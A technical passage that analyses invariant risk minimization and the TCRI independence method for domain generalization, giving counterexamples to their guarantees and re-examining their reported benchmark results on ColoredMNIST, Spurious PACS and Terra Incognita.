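IRM minimizes training loss among the representations that satisfy its constraint, so it picks one that uses the background. Even a classifier that uses only the background does better in training than one that uses only the animal's shape.

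A third training domain in which both means were 1 would expose the problem, because the sum would have a mean of 2. More generally, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that with linear mixtures and unlimited data, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training domains than spurious dimensions, apart from degenerate cases. If there are no more domains than spurious dimensions, and the spurious means are linearly independent, the best solution to IRM's optimization problem uses spurious features.

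This failure comes from the invariance condition itself. The sum is domain-invariant in training but not domain-general, so solving IRM's problem exactly would not help. ICP would have rejected ground alone, sky alone and the pair, since the best weights on the pair differ between the domains. IRM accepts the sum because it can combine features freely, which it has to do if its inputs are pixels.

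### What the gradient penalty misses

The practical penalty, IRMv1, is also weaker than the full condition because it checks only one multiplier for all predictions together. The full condition allows any function as the final layer, so it checks each predicted value separately. Kamath and colleagues show that, because of this difference, IRMv1 can miss the right invariance even with infinitely many training domains, and can do worse than ordinary training.

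In a two-bit model of the coloured digits, shape matches the label (1 or −1) in 90% of images, while colour matches it in 80% in one training domain and 75% in the other. A predictor can take the sign of its output from shape and the size from colour, giving ±0.96 when the two agree and ±0.29 when they don't. Although this predictor uses colour, its penalty is zero in both domains and would be zero for any other strength of the link between colour and label.

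| Predictor | Mean squared error in training | Squared error when colour matches in 10% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Shape and colour, zero penalty | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 0.31 | 0.61 |

IRMv1 ranks the zero-penalty predictor above the shape-only one because the zero-penalty predictor has lower training error. The full condition would exclude it because, among images where it predicts 0.96, the average label is 0.946 in one domain and 0.929 in the other. The sign of its prediction still follows the shape, so the error here is in its confidence. This solution disappears when shape matches the label in less than about 85% of images. In Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits, shape matched the label in 75% of images, which may be one reason their experiment did not reveal the problem.

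*Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that IRMv1 also approximates IRM poorly when each domain has few examples, even if there are enough domains. Other papers change the penalty. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) interprets it as a measure of how sharply the loss varies with the final layer, and replaces the squared gradient with its absolute size. Such changes may improve the approximation, but no penalty for violating invariance can remove the sum of ground and sky, because that sum is invariant.

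### Outside the training range

For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that passes almost any check on the training data but still fails in new domains. Its representation contains only the domain-general features when the spurious features are near their typical values in the training domains. Everywhere else, it contains all the features, and the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training.

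In high dimensions, nearly all training examples fall in the region where the predictor matches the ideal predictor. In one version of the theorem with 100 spurious dimensions, the two differ on at most about four training examples in a million, so the predictor's penalty is tiny. In a new domain far enough from the training ones, it acts like the ordinary predictor on nearly every example. If strong spurious links also reverse there, its error rate can exceed 97%.

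The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find one. With unlimited data, the full constraint would exclude this predictor, because its penalty is slightly above zero. But no realistic amount of data would be enough to distinguish it from the ideal one, so a more exact algorithm would help little. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several alternatives to IRM. The problem would go away if the training domains covered all the values that could occur later, but ordinary training would then probably do about as well.

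### Choosing the simplest invariant representation

Ahuja and colleagues repair IRM by adding an information bottleneck. Among the representations that satisfy IRM's constraint and have a low enough training error, their method chooses the one with the least entropy, meaning the one whose values vary least.

Suppose that Z_dg is 1 or −1 with equal probability and determines the class, and that Z_spu equals Z_dg plus independent noise that is also 1 or −1 with equal probability. As before, the scores Z_dg and Z_dg + 0.25 Z_spu classify all the training examples identically. The first score takes two equally likely values (one bit of entropy) and the second takes four (two bits), so the bottleneck selects Z_dg.

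This works because Z_spu adds its own noise but no extra information about the label, as in the fully informative graph. The guarantee for that graph assumes a linear mixture and, as before, bounded features and a gap between the classes. It allows new domains to contain new values of Z_spu but not of Z_dg, while the guarantee for ordinary training allowed new values of neither.

*Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a related penalty on the information that the representation keeps about the input. On coloured digits whose colour almost determines the class in training, its method reached 74.2% accuracy in the test domain, compared with 71.8% for Ahuja and colleagues' method and 58.0% for IRM.

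Compressing a representation removes redundant spurious features, but it can favour spurious features that predict well. In the animal example, ground plus sky has a lower training error than shape, so a bottleneck tight enough to admit only one feature would keep the background. This is a counterexample to Li and colleagues' argument that a compressed representation will keep the true feature because a spurious one that only looks invariant cannot predict as well on its own.

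### Changing the condition

Better penalties and optimizers can address the gap that Kamath and colleagues found. Addressing the other failures requires more varied domains or different assumptions. Two methods from 2026 change the assumptions by requiring less invariance.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim allow a hidden cause of the label to vary between domains, as in the survey panels with different moral values. A prediction is then a sum over the kinds of people who might be answering:

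P(answer | question) = Σᵤ P(u | question) · P(answer | question, u)

The method assumes that only the last factor is invariant. Training data determine the sum but not its two factors, so several new distributions are consistent with the data. The method therefore trains a predictor against an adversary that varies P(u | question) within those limits, and in an idealized setting it reaches the lowest possible worst-case loss. On coloured digits with the link between colour and label reversed, it had 76% accuracy, while IRM and the other baselines had about 10%. But it also assumes that both factors are simple functions of features from a pretrained model, which is hard to verify for an unrecorded cause.

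Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, let the label's mechanism change, provided that some effect of the label stays stable. This solves the earlier problem of a swab test in a clinic where the disease has become more or less common. Suppose the test is positive for 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in every clinic. If 26% of swabs at a new clinic are positive, the share p of people who are ill can be found without diagnosing anyone there, because 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26 gives p = 20%. Goddard and Xiang apply the same calculation at each value of the other features, which gives the new relation between those features and the label. But the calculation needs unlabelled data from the new clinic, so it is a form of domain adaptation and cannot help a model that has to work there from the first patient.

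## Can the graph's independences recover domain-general features from raw inputs?

IRM and its variants search for a representation whose relationship to the label is the same in every training domain. When there are few training domains, a combination of spurious features can meet this condition. In the causal and anticausal graphs, the hidden domain-general and spurious features are also independent given the label and the domain, a property called target conditioned representation independence (TCRI): Z_dg ⊥ Z_spu | {Y, e}.

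Kaur and colleagues enforced such conditions using recorded values of the spurious attribute, which most image datasets lack. Salaudeen and Koyejo's method therefore learns a substitute for Z_spu alongside Z_dg.

### Three versions of the method

The model computes two lists of numbers from each input, Φ_dg(X) and Φ_spu(X). In the image experiments, Φ_dg and Φ_spu are linear layers on top of the same neural network. Φ_dg is meant to capture Z_dg, and Φ_spu is meant to capture Z_spu.

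The method first appeared in a workshop paper, *Exploiting Causal Chains for Domain Generalization* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2021). It predicts the label from Φ_dg with one predictor shared across domains, because the link between Φ_dg and the label is stable. The link between Φ_spu and the label changes, so each domain has a separate predictor that uses Φ_spu. The method also constrains Φ_dg and Φ_spu to be independent given the label within each domain.

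In 2022, Salaudeen and Koyejo let the per-domain predictors read both representations and added an IRM penalty. The loss in domain e became

α Rᵉ(θ_c∘Φ_dg) + (1 − α) Rᵉ(θₑ∘[Φ_dg, Φ_spu]) + λ · (IRM penalty) + β · D(Φ_dg, Φ_spu)

Here θ_c is the shared linear predictor, θₑ is the predictor for domain e, Rᵉ is the average loss in that domain, and D measures how strongly the two representations depend on each other, conditional on the label. The IRM penalty is the gradient penalty from IRMv1 without the square.

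In 2024, Salaudeen and Koyejo removed the IRM penalty, citing the difficulty of learning domain-general features through invariance. Three parts remained, which the method averages over the training domains:

Rᵉ(θ_c∘Φ_dg) + Rᵉ(θₑ∘[Φ_dg, Φ_spu]) + β · D(Φ_dg, Φ_spu)

After training, the user keeps only Φ_dg and θ_c. A new domain has no predictor of its own, so Φ_spu is no longer needed. But if the user believes that the new domain closely resembles one of the training domains, they can apply that training domain's predictor and benefit from the spurious features too.

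### Measuring dependence

Two representations can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, so D should detect nonlinear relations as well. Salaudeen and Koyejo use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For the n examples in one domain that share a label, it is

HSIC = (1/n²) tr(K H L H)

K is a table of similarities between examples. Its entry for examples i and j is exp(−‖Φ_dg(xᵢ) − Φ_dg(xⱼ)‖²/2σ²), which is 1 if the two have the same Φ_dg and close to 0 if their Φ_dg values are far apart. L is the same kind of table for Φ_spu. The matrix H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts the average of each row and column. The trace multiplies matching entries of the two centred tables and adds the products. HSIC is therefore large when pairs of examples that are unusually similar in one representation are also unusually similar in the other.

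If four coyote pictures have Φ_dg values of 1, 1, −1 and −1 and the same Φ_spu values, HSIC is about 0.19 (with σ = 1). If their Φ_spu values are instead 1, −1, 1 and −1, every combination occurs once and HSIC is zero. The 2024 paper has 1/n² in H where it should have 1/n. This must be a misprint, because with 1/n² the independent features in this example would have an HSIC of 0.18.

With unlimited data, HSIC with this kernel is zero only if the two representations are independent. With few examples, this estimate is positive on average even when they are independent. Conditioning on the label makes this bias worse because it divides the data. The experiments use a default batch of 64 digits from each domain, which contains only about 32 examples of each label.

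One cannot sort examples by label when the label is continuous, like a harvest. For their Gaussian simulation, Salaudeen and Koyejo used the partial covariance instead:

Cov(Φ_dg, Φ_spu) − Cov(Φ_dg, Y) Cov(Y, Φ_spu) / Var(Y)

This detects only linear dependence, which is enough for jointly normal variables. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin and Deka, 2022) offers a more general measure for continuous labels. Its method predicts kernel features of the unwanted variable from Y, then penalizes any dependence between the representation and the errors of that prediction. The prediction step has to run only once, before training, because the unwanted variable is recorded. In TCRI the unwanted variable is Φ_spu, which changes throughout training, so the step would have to be repeated.

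### The total information criterion

Two constant representations are independent of each other and useless. The method therefore also needs the total information criterion, which says that the two representations together lose nothing important. The 2022 version states this with mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another:

I(Φ_dg(X), Φ_spu(X); Y) = I(Z_dg, Z_spu; Y)

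The 2024 version is stronger. It requires a linear map that turns the pair [Φ_dg(X), Φ_spu(X)] into [Z_dg, Z_spu] in every training domain.

The loss promotes this criterion only through the per-domain predictors, which are accurate if the representations contain what is useful for predicting Y. That supports the 2022 version but not the 2024 one. If Z_dg includes an animal's posture and posture does not help identify the species, the loss does not reward keeping it. So the 2024 theory assumes much of what it would need to show when it assumes that the network has recovered the hidden features up to a linear map.

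### What the proof covers

Proposition 4.5 of the 2024 paper states that Φ_dg(X) = Z_dg if and only if TCRI holds. It assumes that both representations correlate with Y and satisfy the total information criterion, and that the data are Markov and faithful to one of the three graphs.

The "only if" part wrongly infers Φ_spu = Z_spu from Φ_dg = Z_dg. If Φ_spu did equal Z_spu, the independence would follow by d-separation in the causal and anticausal graphs, though not in the fully informative one. But Φ_spu could instead equal Z_dg + Z_spu. A linear map could then recover Z_spu by subtracting Φ_dg from Φ_spu, so the total information criterion would hold while TCRI fails. The error does little harm because Φ_dg is still correct.

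The "if" part matters more, since it is supposed to guarantee that a model satisfying TCRI has found Z_dg. The proof supposes that TCRI holds and derives a contradiction in two cases:

- Φ_dg contains only part of Z_dg. The rest must then be in Φ_spu. Both parts cause Y, so Y is a collider between them, and conditioning on it makes them dependent.
- Φ_dg contains only part of Z_spu. The rest is again in Φ_spu, and the proof appeals to faithfulness to conclude that the two parts are dependent.

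These cases leave out several possibilities, including blends of the two features. Take the earlier Gaussian system with s = 0.1 as the only training domain. Given Y, Z_dg has variance 0.00862 and Z_spu has variance 0.01, and the two are independent. Now let

Φ_dg = Z_dg + Z_spu

Φ_spu = Z_dg − 0.862 Z_spu

Given Y, their covariance is 0.00862 − 0.862 × 0.01 = 0. Because they are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent given Y, so TCRI holds for a representation that mixes the two features.

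A second domain with s = 0.2 rules this blend out. The variances given Y become 0.0244 and 0.04, and the covariance of the two blends is about −0.010. No blend of these two features passes in both domains, because the ratio of the variances has changed. TCRI thus needs domains that differ in the right way, a condition the proposition does not state.

### Swapping the two representations

Even if we rule out blends, the two features can swap places. Let Φ_dg = Z_spu and Φ_spu = Z_dg. Independence is symmetric, so TCRI still holds. Both representations correlate with Y, and a linear map that reverses their order satisfies the total information criterion. Every condition of the proposition holds, yet the representation the user keeps is entirely spurious. The proof doesn't cover this case because it relies on Φ_dg leaving out part of Z_spu, and here Φ_dg contains all of Z_spu.

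If Z_dg and Z_spu had different known dimensions, the model could not swap them. Salaudeen and Koyejo do not know the dimensions and make the two representations the same size, so the training loss has to determine which is which.

We can calculate the loss for the Gaussian system with both training domains. The table also includes a third arrangement, in which Φ_dg is the ordinary pooled predictor and Φ_spu is a constant. The independence penalty is zero in all three arrangements.

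| Squared error | Correct | Swapped | Pooled predictor, Φ_spu constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared predictor | 0.0625 | 0.0194 | 0.0179 |
| Per-domain predictors reading both (2024) | 0.0165 | 0.0165 | 0.0169 |
| **Total, 2024 loss** | 0.0790 | 0.0359 | 0.0348 |
| Per-domain predictors reading only Φ_spu (2021) | 0.0188 | 0.0625 | 0.0875 |
| **Total, 2021 loss** | 0.0813 | 0.0819 | 0.1054 |

Under the 2024 loss, the correct arrangement is the worst of the three. The per-domain predictors read both representations, so their loss doesn't depend on which representation holds which feature. Only the shared predictor's loss distinguishes the arrangements, and it favours the spurious feature, which predicts better in training. The shared predictor also favours colour in the coloured digits, because colour matches the label in 85% of training images on average and shape in only 75%.

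The shared predictor favours the domain-general features if the spurious link varies enough between training domains. If colour matches the label in 90% of images in one domain and 10% in the other, any rule based on colour alone is right half the time, so a rule based on shape does better. The simulation in the 2022 paper was also favourable in this respect, with exponential noise whose scale was ten times larger in one domain than in the other. The shared predictor's squared error works out at about 0.11 with Z_dg and 0.27 with Z_spu.

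A constant Φ_spu is a more general problem for the 2024 loss. If Φ_dg is large enough to hold everything useful in X, the shared predictor can match ordinary training, the per-domain predictors can be as accurate as possible, and the independence penalty is zero. All three terms are then minimized, whatever β is. The proposition excludes this case by assuming that Φ_spu correlates with Y, but the loss does not enforce that assumption. Salaudeen and Koyejo suggest verifying it by checking whether the learned predictors do better than chance. That check would not work here, because the per-domain predictors also use Φ_dg. Training a predictor on Φ_spu alone would reveal the problem.

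Salaudeen and Koyejo simulated this Gaussian system and report nearly correct weights of 1.01 on Z_dg and 0.06 on Z_spu. Those weights do not minimize the printed loss, so they must come from the starting point or some other detail of the training.

The 2021 design handles both problems better. A constant Φ_spu raises the loss because the per-domain predictors have no other input. The swap raises it too, provided that the two prediction losses count equally. Z_dg gives the same error with a shared predictor as with separate ones, because its best weight is the same in every domain, whereas Z_spu gives a lower error with separate predictors. The total is therefore lower when Z_spu is in Φ_spu, unless a single predictor from Z_spu is optimal in all the training domains, in which case the two arrangements tie. The difference can be small, as it is here (0.0813 against 0.0819). Letting the per-domain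 predictors use both representations removed this advantage.

The IRM penalty in the 2022 version can restore it. The best weight on Z_spu differs between the two domains, so a shared predictor that uses Z_spu incurs a penalty and one that uses Z_dg does not. But the penalty's weight, λ, has to be large enough to outweigh the lower training error from using Z_spu. With α = 0.75, as in the 2022 simulation, and θ_c fixed at 1, λ would have to exceed about 3.4 in this Gaussian system. Salaudeen and Koyejo used λ = 0.1 in their simulation, where the shared predictor's loss already favored the correct arrangement over the swap.

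No value of λ helps if the spurious link is the same in all the training domains. Salaudeen and Koyejo concede in Remark 5.5 of the 2022 paper that if the spurious representation gives an invariant predictor, either representation may end up as Φ_dg. They suggest testing for this failure by applying each domain's own predictor to the other domains. If the predictors all give similar results, the user should suspect the failure, but they leave a fix to future work. The test can also raise a false alarm, because Z_spu adds nothing to Z_dg in the fully informative graph, so the best per-domain predictors agree even when Φ_dg is correct.

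The 2024 paper does not repeat the remark, but without the IRM penalty, the swap satisfies every stated condition even when the spurious link varies between domains.

### A spurious feature among the general ones

Suppose that Z_spu has two parts, the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky, with independent noise terms. The paths between ground and sky are ground ← Y → sky, ground ← e → sky, and one through the picture X. Conditioning on Y and e blocks the first two, and the third is blocked because X is a collider that we don't condition on. Ground and sky are therefore independent given Y and e.

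We can therefore put the animal's shape and the sky in Φ_dg and leave the ground in Φ_spu. The two representations are independent given Y and e, and together they contain all three features. So TCRI and the total information criterion both hold, even though Φ_dg contains the sky, which is a spurious feature.

The proof's appeal to faithfulness does not exclude this. Faithfulness rules out only independences that the graph does not imply, and a graph with separate nodes for ground and sky implies this one. The proof would also have to assume that no part of Z_spu is independent of the rest given Y and e. That might hold if the time of day affects both sky and ground within a domain, but it is a strong assumption about all the spurious features in a picture.

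The shared predictor makes the problem worse, because the sky helps it predict in training. We can see this with the earlier numbers for shape, ground and sky. The error rates below are averages over two domains. The classifier in the second row gives shape a weight of 1 and sky a weight of 0.75.

| Φ_dg | Φ_spu | TCRI | Invariant in training | Training error | Error if background links reverse |
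|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Ground, sky | yes | yes | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Shape, sky | Ground | yes | no | 10.8% | 36.5% |
| Shape, ground + sky | Ground − sky | yes | yes | 7.2% | 53.4% |

The IRM penalty excludes the second row because the sky's link to the label differs between the two training domains. It doesn't exclude the third row, because the sum of ground and sky still passes the invariance test. TCRI doesn't exclude the third row either, because the sum and difference of two independent normal variables with equal variances are independent of each other.

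This contradicts Theorem 5.4 of the 2022 paper, under which TCRI and domain invariance together recover Z_dg. (The theorem is about the causal graph, but the example also works if shape causes the label.) In the proof, any spurious feature in Φ_dg is a collider between Y and e, so conditioning on it would make them dependent. This holds for ground and sky separately, but their changes cancel in the sum. Adding TCRI does not, in general, remove IRM's need for more training domains than spurious dimensions, a limit that the workshop paper cites.

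TCRI does exclude the sum of ground and sky in some cases. Suppose the noise variances of ground and sky are 2 and 1 in one domain, and 1 and 2 in the other. The sum has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 3 in both domains, so IRM accepts it. TCRI also requires Φ_spu to be another combination, c × ground + d × sky, that is independent of the sum. This means 2c + d = 0 in one domain and c + 2d = 0 in the other, so both c and d are zero. Φ_spu would then contain nothing about the background, which violates the total information criterion. Adding TCRI to invariance excludes the sum here because the domains differ in their noise as well as their means.

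### Splitting the general features

A representation can also fail by leaving out part of Z_dg. TCRI partly guards against this in the causal graph. Suppose that rainfall and fertiliser determine the harvest, and that the model puts rainfall in Φ_dg and fertiliser in Φ_spu. Among districts with the same harvest, the wetter ones used less fertiliser, so the two representations are dependent given the harvest, which TCRI penalises. Salaudeen and Koyejo make the same point with their circle example, where a point inside the circle that is far to one side must have a height near the middle.

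This protection relies on faithfulness. Suppose a label with four values records whether an animal is large and whether it has feathers, and separate, independent features determine the two answers. The two features are then independent given the label, although both cause it. The 2022 proof does not cover such cases. One step requires the mutual information between two causes given Y to be greater than zero, but the printed inequality is only "at least zero", which is true of any two variables.

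The step that rules out splitting features between Φ_dg and Φ_spu fails in the anticausal graph. Jiang and Veitch point out that the label has no causal parents in such problems, so no arrows meet at Y. If Y is flu, and flu is the common cause of two laboratory test results, conditioning on Y makes the results independent. A model can therefore put one test in Φ_dg and the other in Φ_spu and still satisfy TCRI.

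This reduces accuracy but not stability. If flu is equally common in every domain, each test is domain-general on its own. Suppose each test result is 1 for ill people and −1 for healthy ones, plus normal noise of variance 1, and half the people tested are ill. A classifier that uses one test is wrong 15.9% of the time in every domain, and one that uses both is wrong 7.9% of the time.

The shared predictor corrects this, since moving the second test into Φ_dg lowers the predictor's error. But moving the sky into Φ_dg lowers the error too. When all the effects of Y have independent noise, the independence penalty is zero however we divide them between the two representations. The penalty then doesn't show which effects are stable, and minimizing the shared predictor's error brings any effect that helps in training into Φ_dg. Only differences between the training domains can distinguish the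 stable tests from the unstable background, and to use those differences the loss needs a term that rewards invariance.

### What it takes to identify hidden features

Research on causal representation learning asks a more general question: when do data determine the hidden variables behind raw inputs, and up to what ambiguities? A feature is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it up to harmless changes, such as a change of units. Garg and colleagues explain that this is impossible with independent samples from a single distribution unless one adds strong assumptions. They set out conditions under which several domains can help:

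- The process that turns hidden variables into observations is the same in every domain.
- The domains share a causal model, and each domain changes only some of its mechanisms.
- The changed mechanisms are sufficiently different from the originals. In a finite sample, very small changes are undetectable, so Garg and colleagues set a minimum size.

TCRI also assumes a fixed process (the function Γ) and a shared causal model. The 2024 proposition lacks a condition on how much the domains differ, and the Gaussian blend shows why it needs one.

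According to Garg and colleagues, most existing results assume unlimited data and perfect interventions on one hidden variable at a time. In practice, domains usually differ in several mechanisms at once, samples are limited, and the data identify the hidden variables only partly. Their method therefore estimates a probability distribution over possible answers. It also has to handle a version of the swap, in which exchanging hidden variables produces separate, unequal peaks in that distribution.

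In one application, researchers analysed answers to the World Values Survey, treating countries as domains. The method found hidden variables that they interpreted as economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism. It did not label these variables, so the researchers needed a separate procedure to work out what each one meant.

TCRI has an easier task because it needs to separate only two groups of features, without finding every hidden variable or the arrows between them, and because it can use the labels. But it also has to determine which group is stable, and independence is symmetric between the two.

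## How well did the independence method work in experiments?

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024) tested TCRI on simulated data and three image datasets. When they chose models without using the test domain, TCRI had the highest average accuracy and the highest worst-domain accuracy on all three. Its results were less favourable for individual domains and when they chose models in a different way.

### The simulation

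The simulation uses the earlier Gaussian system, in which Z_dg causes the label and the label causes Z_spu. It has the same two training domains and 5,000 samples. Salaudeen and Koyejo report the weights each method learned. The last column applies the earlier error formula to a new domain where the noise on Z_spu has risen to t = 1.

| Method | Weight on Z_dg | Weight on Z_spu | Squared error at t = 1 |
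|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| IRM | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| TCRI | 1.01 | 0.06 | 0.059 |
| Regression on Z_dg alone | 1.04 | 0.00 | 0.063 |

TCRI comes close to the domain-general predictor, but its weights do not minimize the loss printed in the paper. The result therefore supports the training procedure more than the theory behind it.

IRM probably failed here because its penalty was too weak. With IRMv1's squared-gradient penalty, Z_dg alone has a lower loss than the pooled weights only if the penalty weight λ exceeds about 190. In a similar simulation in their 2022 paper, Salaudeen and Koyejo set IRM's λ to 0.1, and IRM again learned almost the same weights as ERM.

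### Three sets of images

ColoredMNIST is the set of red and green digits described earlier. Colour matches the label in 90%, 80% or 10% of images, depending on the domain, and a classifier that uses only shape can score at most 75%.

Spurious PACS rearranges PACS, a dataset of 1,670 photos, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches in seven classes (*Using Diffusion Models as Generative Replay in Continual Federated Learning*, 2024). Salaudeen and Koyejo left out the sketches and merged the classes into two, urban (dog, guitar, house, person) and non-urban (elephant, giraffe, horse). In the first domain, the urban pictures are cartoons and the non-urban ones are paintings. The second domain reverses this, and the third contains only photos. A classifier that used only style could therefore be right on every picture in one of the first two domains and wrong on every picture in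 the other.

Terra Incognita contains images from Beery and colleagues' camera traps. The usual version has 24,788 images in ten classes from the four sites with the most images, according to *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021). Each site is a domain.

In all three sets, each domain is used in turn as the test domain while the method trains on the others. The table gives average and worst-domain accuracy in percent, including figures for Causal IRL from Salaudeen and Koyejo's published version.

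| Method | ColoredMNIST | Spurious PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.6 / 10.0 | 57.2 / 31.2 | 44.2 / 35.1 |
| IRM | 51.7 / 9.9 | 54.7 / 30.3 | 38.9 / 32.6 |
| Rival with the best average | 52.0 / 9.9 (GroupDRO) | 58.8 / 37.5 (VREx) | 48.6 / 38.4 (Causal IRL) |
| TCRI | 59.6 / 45.1 | 63.4 / 62.3 | 49.2 / 40.4 |

GroupDRO concentrates on the training domain with the highest loss, VREx penalizes differences in loss between training domains, and Causal IRL matches the distributions of features.

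### One run produces the ColoredMNIST gain

The ColoredMNIST averages combine three very different runs:

| Colour matches the label in the test domain | In the training domains | ERM | TCRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% and 10% | 71.6% | 67.2% |
| 80% | 90% and 10% | 73.1% | 65.6% |
| 10% | 90% and 80% | 10.0% | 45.9% |

In the first two runs, the link between colour and label reverses between training domains. No colour-only rule is right for more than 55% of the pooled training images, so ERM learns the shape and nearly reaches the 75% ceiling. TCRI does worse than ERM in both runs. In the third run, a colour-only rule is right for 85% of the training images, so ERM relies on colour and scores exactly what a colour-only classifier would.

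TCRI's 45.9% in that run is far better than 10%, but random guessing would score 50%. (The worst-domain figure of 45.1% is slightly lower, probably because it is the average of the lowest scores from each repeat.) Random guessing would also have a higher worst-domain accuracy than every method on ColoredMNIST, and than every method except TCRI on Spurious PACS.

A model that has learned nothing can thus score well on worst-domain accuracy. Another two-class task in the 2022 paper, built from the VLCS image collection, has models tell animate from inanimate objects. The version of TCRI with the highest worst-domain accuracy scored 49.6%, 50.4% and 55.7% in the three domains, while ERM scored 37.9%, 47.1% and 82.7%. Salaudeen and Koyejo treat the small spread between domains as evidence of stability, but random guessing would also score about 50% in every domain.

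### Choosing which model to keep

Each method has settings, such as the learning rate and the weight on its penalty, that affect the model it produces. For the 2024 ColoredMNIST tests, Salaudeen and Koyejo tried 25 random combinations of these settings, with five restarts each. They followed the search scheme of DomainBed, a framework that *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) describes as a response to the field's lack of a common protocol.

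Researchers usually keep the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. In the third ColoredMNIST run, this rule favours the wrong models because colour predicts the label better than shape does in training.

Salaudeen and Koyejo used the accuracy rule for all the methods they compared with TCRI. For TCRI on ColoredMNIST and Spurious PACS, they propose keeping the model whose two representations have the lowest dependence given the label, also measured on held-out training images. The results on those two data sets therefore depend on both the training method and the selection rule.

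To separate the two, they also chose each method's model using held-out images from the test domain. A real user could not do this, but it shows whether the search produced any good model.

| Method, selected with test-domain data | ColoredMNIST | Spurious PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.8 / 38.4 | 59.2 / 38.4 | 52.9 / 42.0 |
| IRM | 68.9 / 62.0 | 67.5 / 53.9 | 42.6 / 30.8 |
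| IB-IRM | 68.4 / 58.5 | 69.0 / 62.3 | 32.8 / 20.4 |
| TCRI | 70.4 / 65.7 | 69.5 / 62.3 | 51.2 / 43.0 |

IB-IRM is Ahuja and colleagues' version of IRM with an information bottleneck. Two entries in the paper's summary of these results look like mistakes. IRM's worst-site accuracy on Terra Incognita is listed as 42.7%, which is higher than its average, so the table here uses 30.8% from the results for individual sites. ERM's worst-domain figure on ColoredMNIST may be a copying error, because both the figure and its margin of error are the same as on Spurious PACS. The corresponding figure in the 2022 paper was 26.5%.

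On ColoredMNIST, IRM's worst-domain accuracy rises from 9.9% to 62.0% when the accuracy rule is no longer used to select the model. IRM's search had already produced models that mostly ignored colour, but that rule had discarded them. TCRI's lead over IRM shrinks from 35 percentage points to about four, so most of the original gap came from how the models were selected.

A good selection rule that needs no test data would be valuable, but this one has an obvious weakness: two representations can have low dependence because one of them contains almost no information. In the 2022 experiments on ColoredMNIST, the rule failed to select the best available model in every run. The HSIC version of TCRI scored 54.7%, 60.1% and 53.0% with models selected by the independence rule, and 68.2%, 67.7% and 56.4% with models selected using test-domain data.

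Terra Incognita gives a fairer comparison of training methods, because Salaudeen and Koyejo recommend the ordinary accuracy rule there for TCRI too. With that rule, TCRI averages five points more than ERM, but it beats the best rivals by only 0.6 points on average (over Causal IRL) and 0.5 points in the worst domain (over GroupDRO), well within the margins of error. When the test domain is used for selection, ERM has a higher average than TCRI. This is unsurprising, because Salaudeen and Koyejo assign camera-trap pictures to the fully informative graph, where the two kinds of feature are not independent given the label.

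Selecting with test-domain data also inflates the scores, because the experimenter picks the best of many attempts. *NICO Towards Better Benchmarking for Domain Generalization* (2023) calls this kind of problem "oracle leaking" and proposes a benchmark that reduces it.

### What the learned predictors use

We can check whether training separated colour from shape by looking at TCRI's per-domain predictors. The separation seems to have worked well in the run where colour matched 80% of labels in one training domain and 10% in the other. The predictor for the 80% domain scored 90.1%, 79.9% and 10.4% in the three domains, almost exactly the rates at which colour matches the label. The shared predictor, which the user keeps, scored between 68.5% and 69.0% in all three.

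The separation is much less clear in the run that matters most, with training domains of 90% and 80%. The shared predictor scored 65.6% and 63.4% in those domains and 44.1% in the reversed one. From the 90% domain to the reversed one, a colour-only rule would lose 80 points and a shape-only rule would lose none. The shared predictor lost 21.5 points, so it was about a quarter as sensitive to colour as a colour-only rule. Salaudeen and Koyejo's statement that it does not use colour is therefore too strong for this run.

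The per-domain predictors in this run also did not isolate colour. They scored about 75% in the domain where colour alone would give 90%. The two predictors had nearly the same accuracy in all three domains, which the 2022 paper describes as the warning sign of a spurious feature that looks invariant.

Another test removed the per-domain prediction loss, which is meant to enforce the total information criterion. Average accuracy on ColoredMNIST fell from 59.6% to 51.8%, and worst-domain accuracy fell from 45.1% to 27.7%. A drop is expected, because without that loss nothing trains Φ_spu to contain useful information. But the worst-domain figures have margins of 6.7 and 8.9 points. If these are standard errors, the 17-point drop is only about 1.6 times its standard error, which is weak evidence that the loss helps.

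### Identical scores on Spurious PACS

TCRI's largest worst-domain lead in the 2024 results is on Spurious PACS, where it scored 62.3% and no rival exceeded 37.7%. The 2024 paper labels this as the result of the version that measures dependence with HSIC. The 2022 paper reports the same figures for a version that penalizes covariance, so the 2024 label is probably wrong. In the 2022 paper, the HSIC version averaged 52.0%, below ERM's average of 57.2%, and scored 35.1% in its worst domain.

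The figures for the competing methods ERM, IRM, GroupDRO and VREx are also the same in both papers. In 2022, Salaudeen and Koyejo tried four random combinations of settings for TCRI but used default settings for the other methods, which gave TCRI an advantage.

The scores for individual domains raise a bigger problem:

| Method and selection rule | Urban cartoons, non-urban paintings | Urban paintings, non-urban cartoons | Photos |
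|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, training accuracy | 31.2% | 42.8% | 97.6% |
| TCRI (HSIC), independence | 35.1% | 52.5% | 68.5% |
| TCRI (covariance), independence | 62.8% | 62.3% | 65.0% |
| TCRI (covariance), test-domain data | 62.8% | 62.3% | 65.0% |
| TCRI (HSIC), test-domain data | 64.0% | 62.3% | 82.4% |
| IRM, test-domain data | 62.8% | 53.9% | 85.8% |
| IB-IRM, test-domain data | 62.8% | 62.3% | 81.8% |

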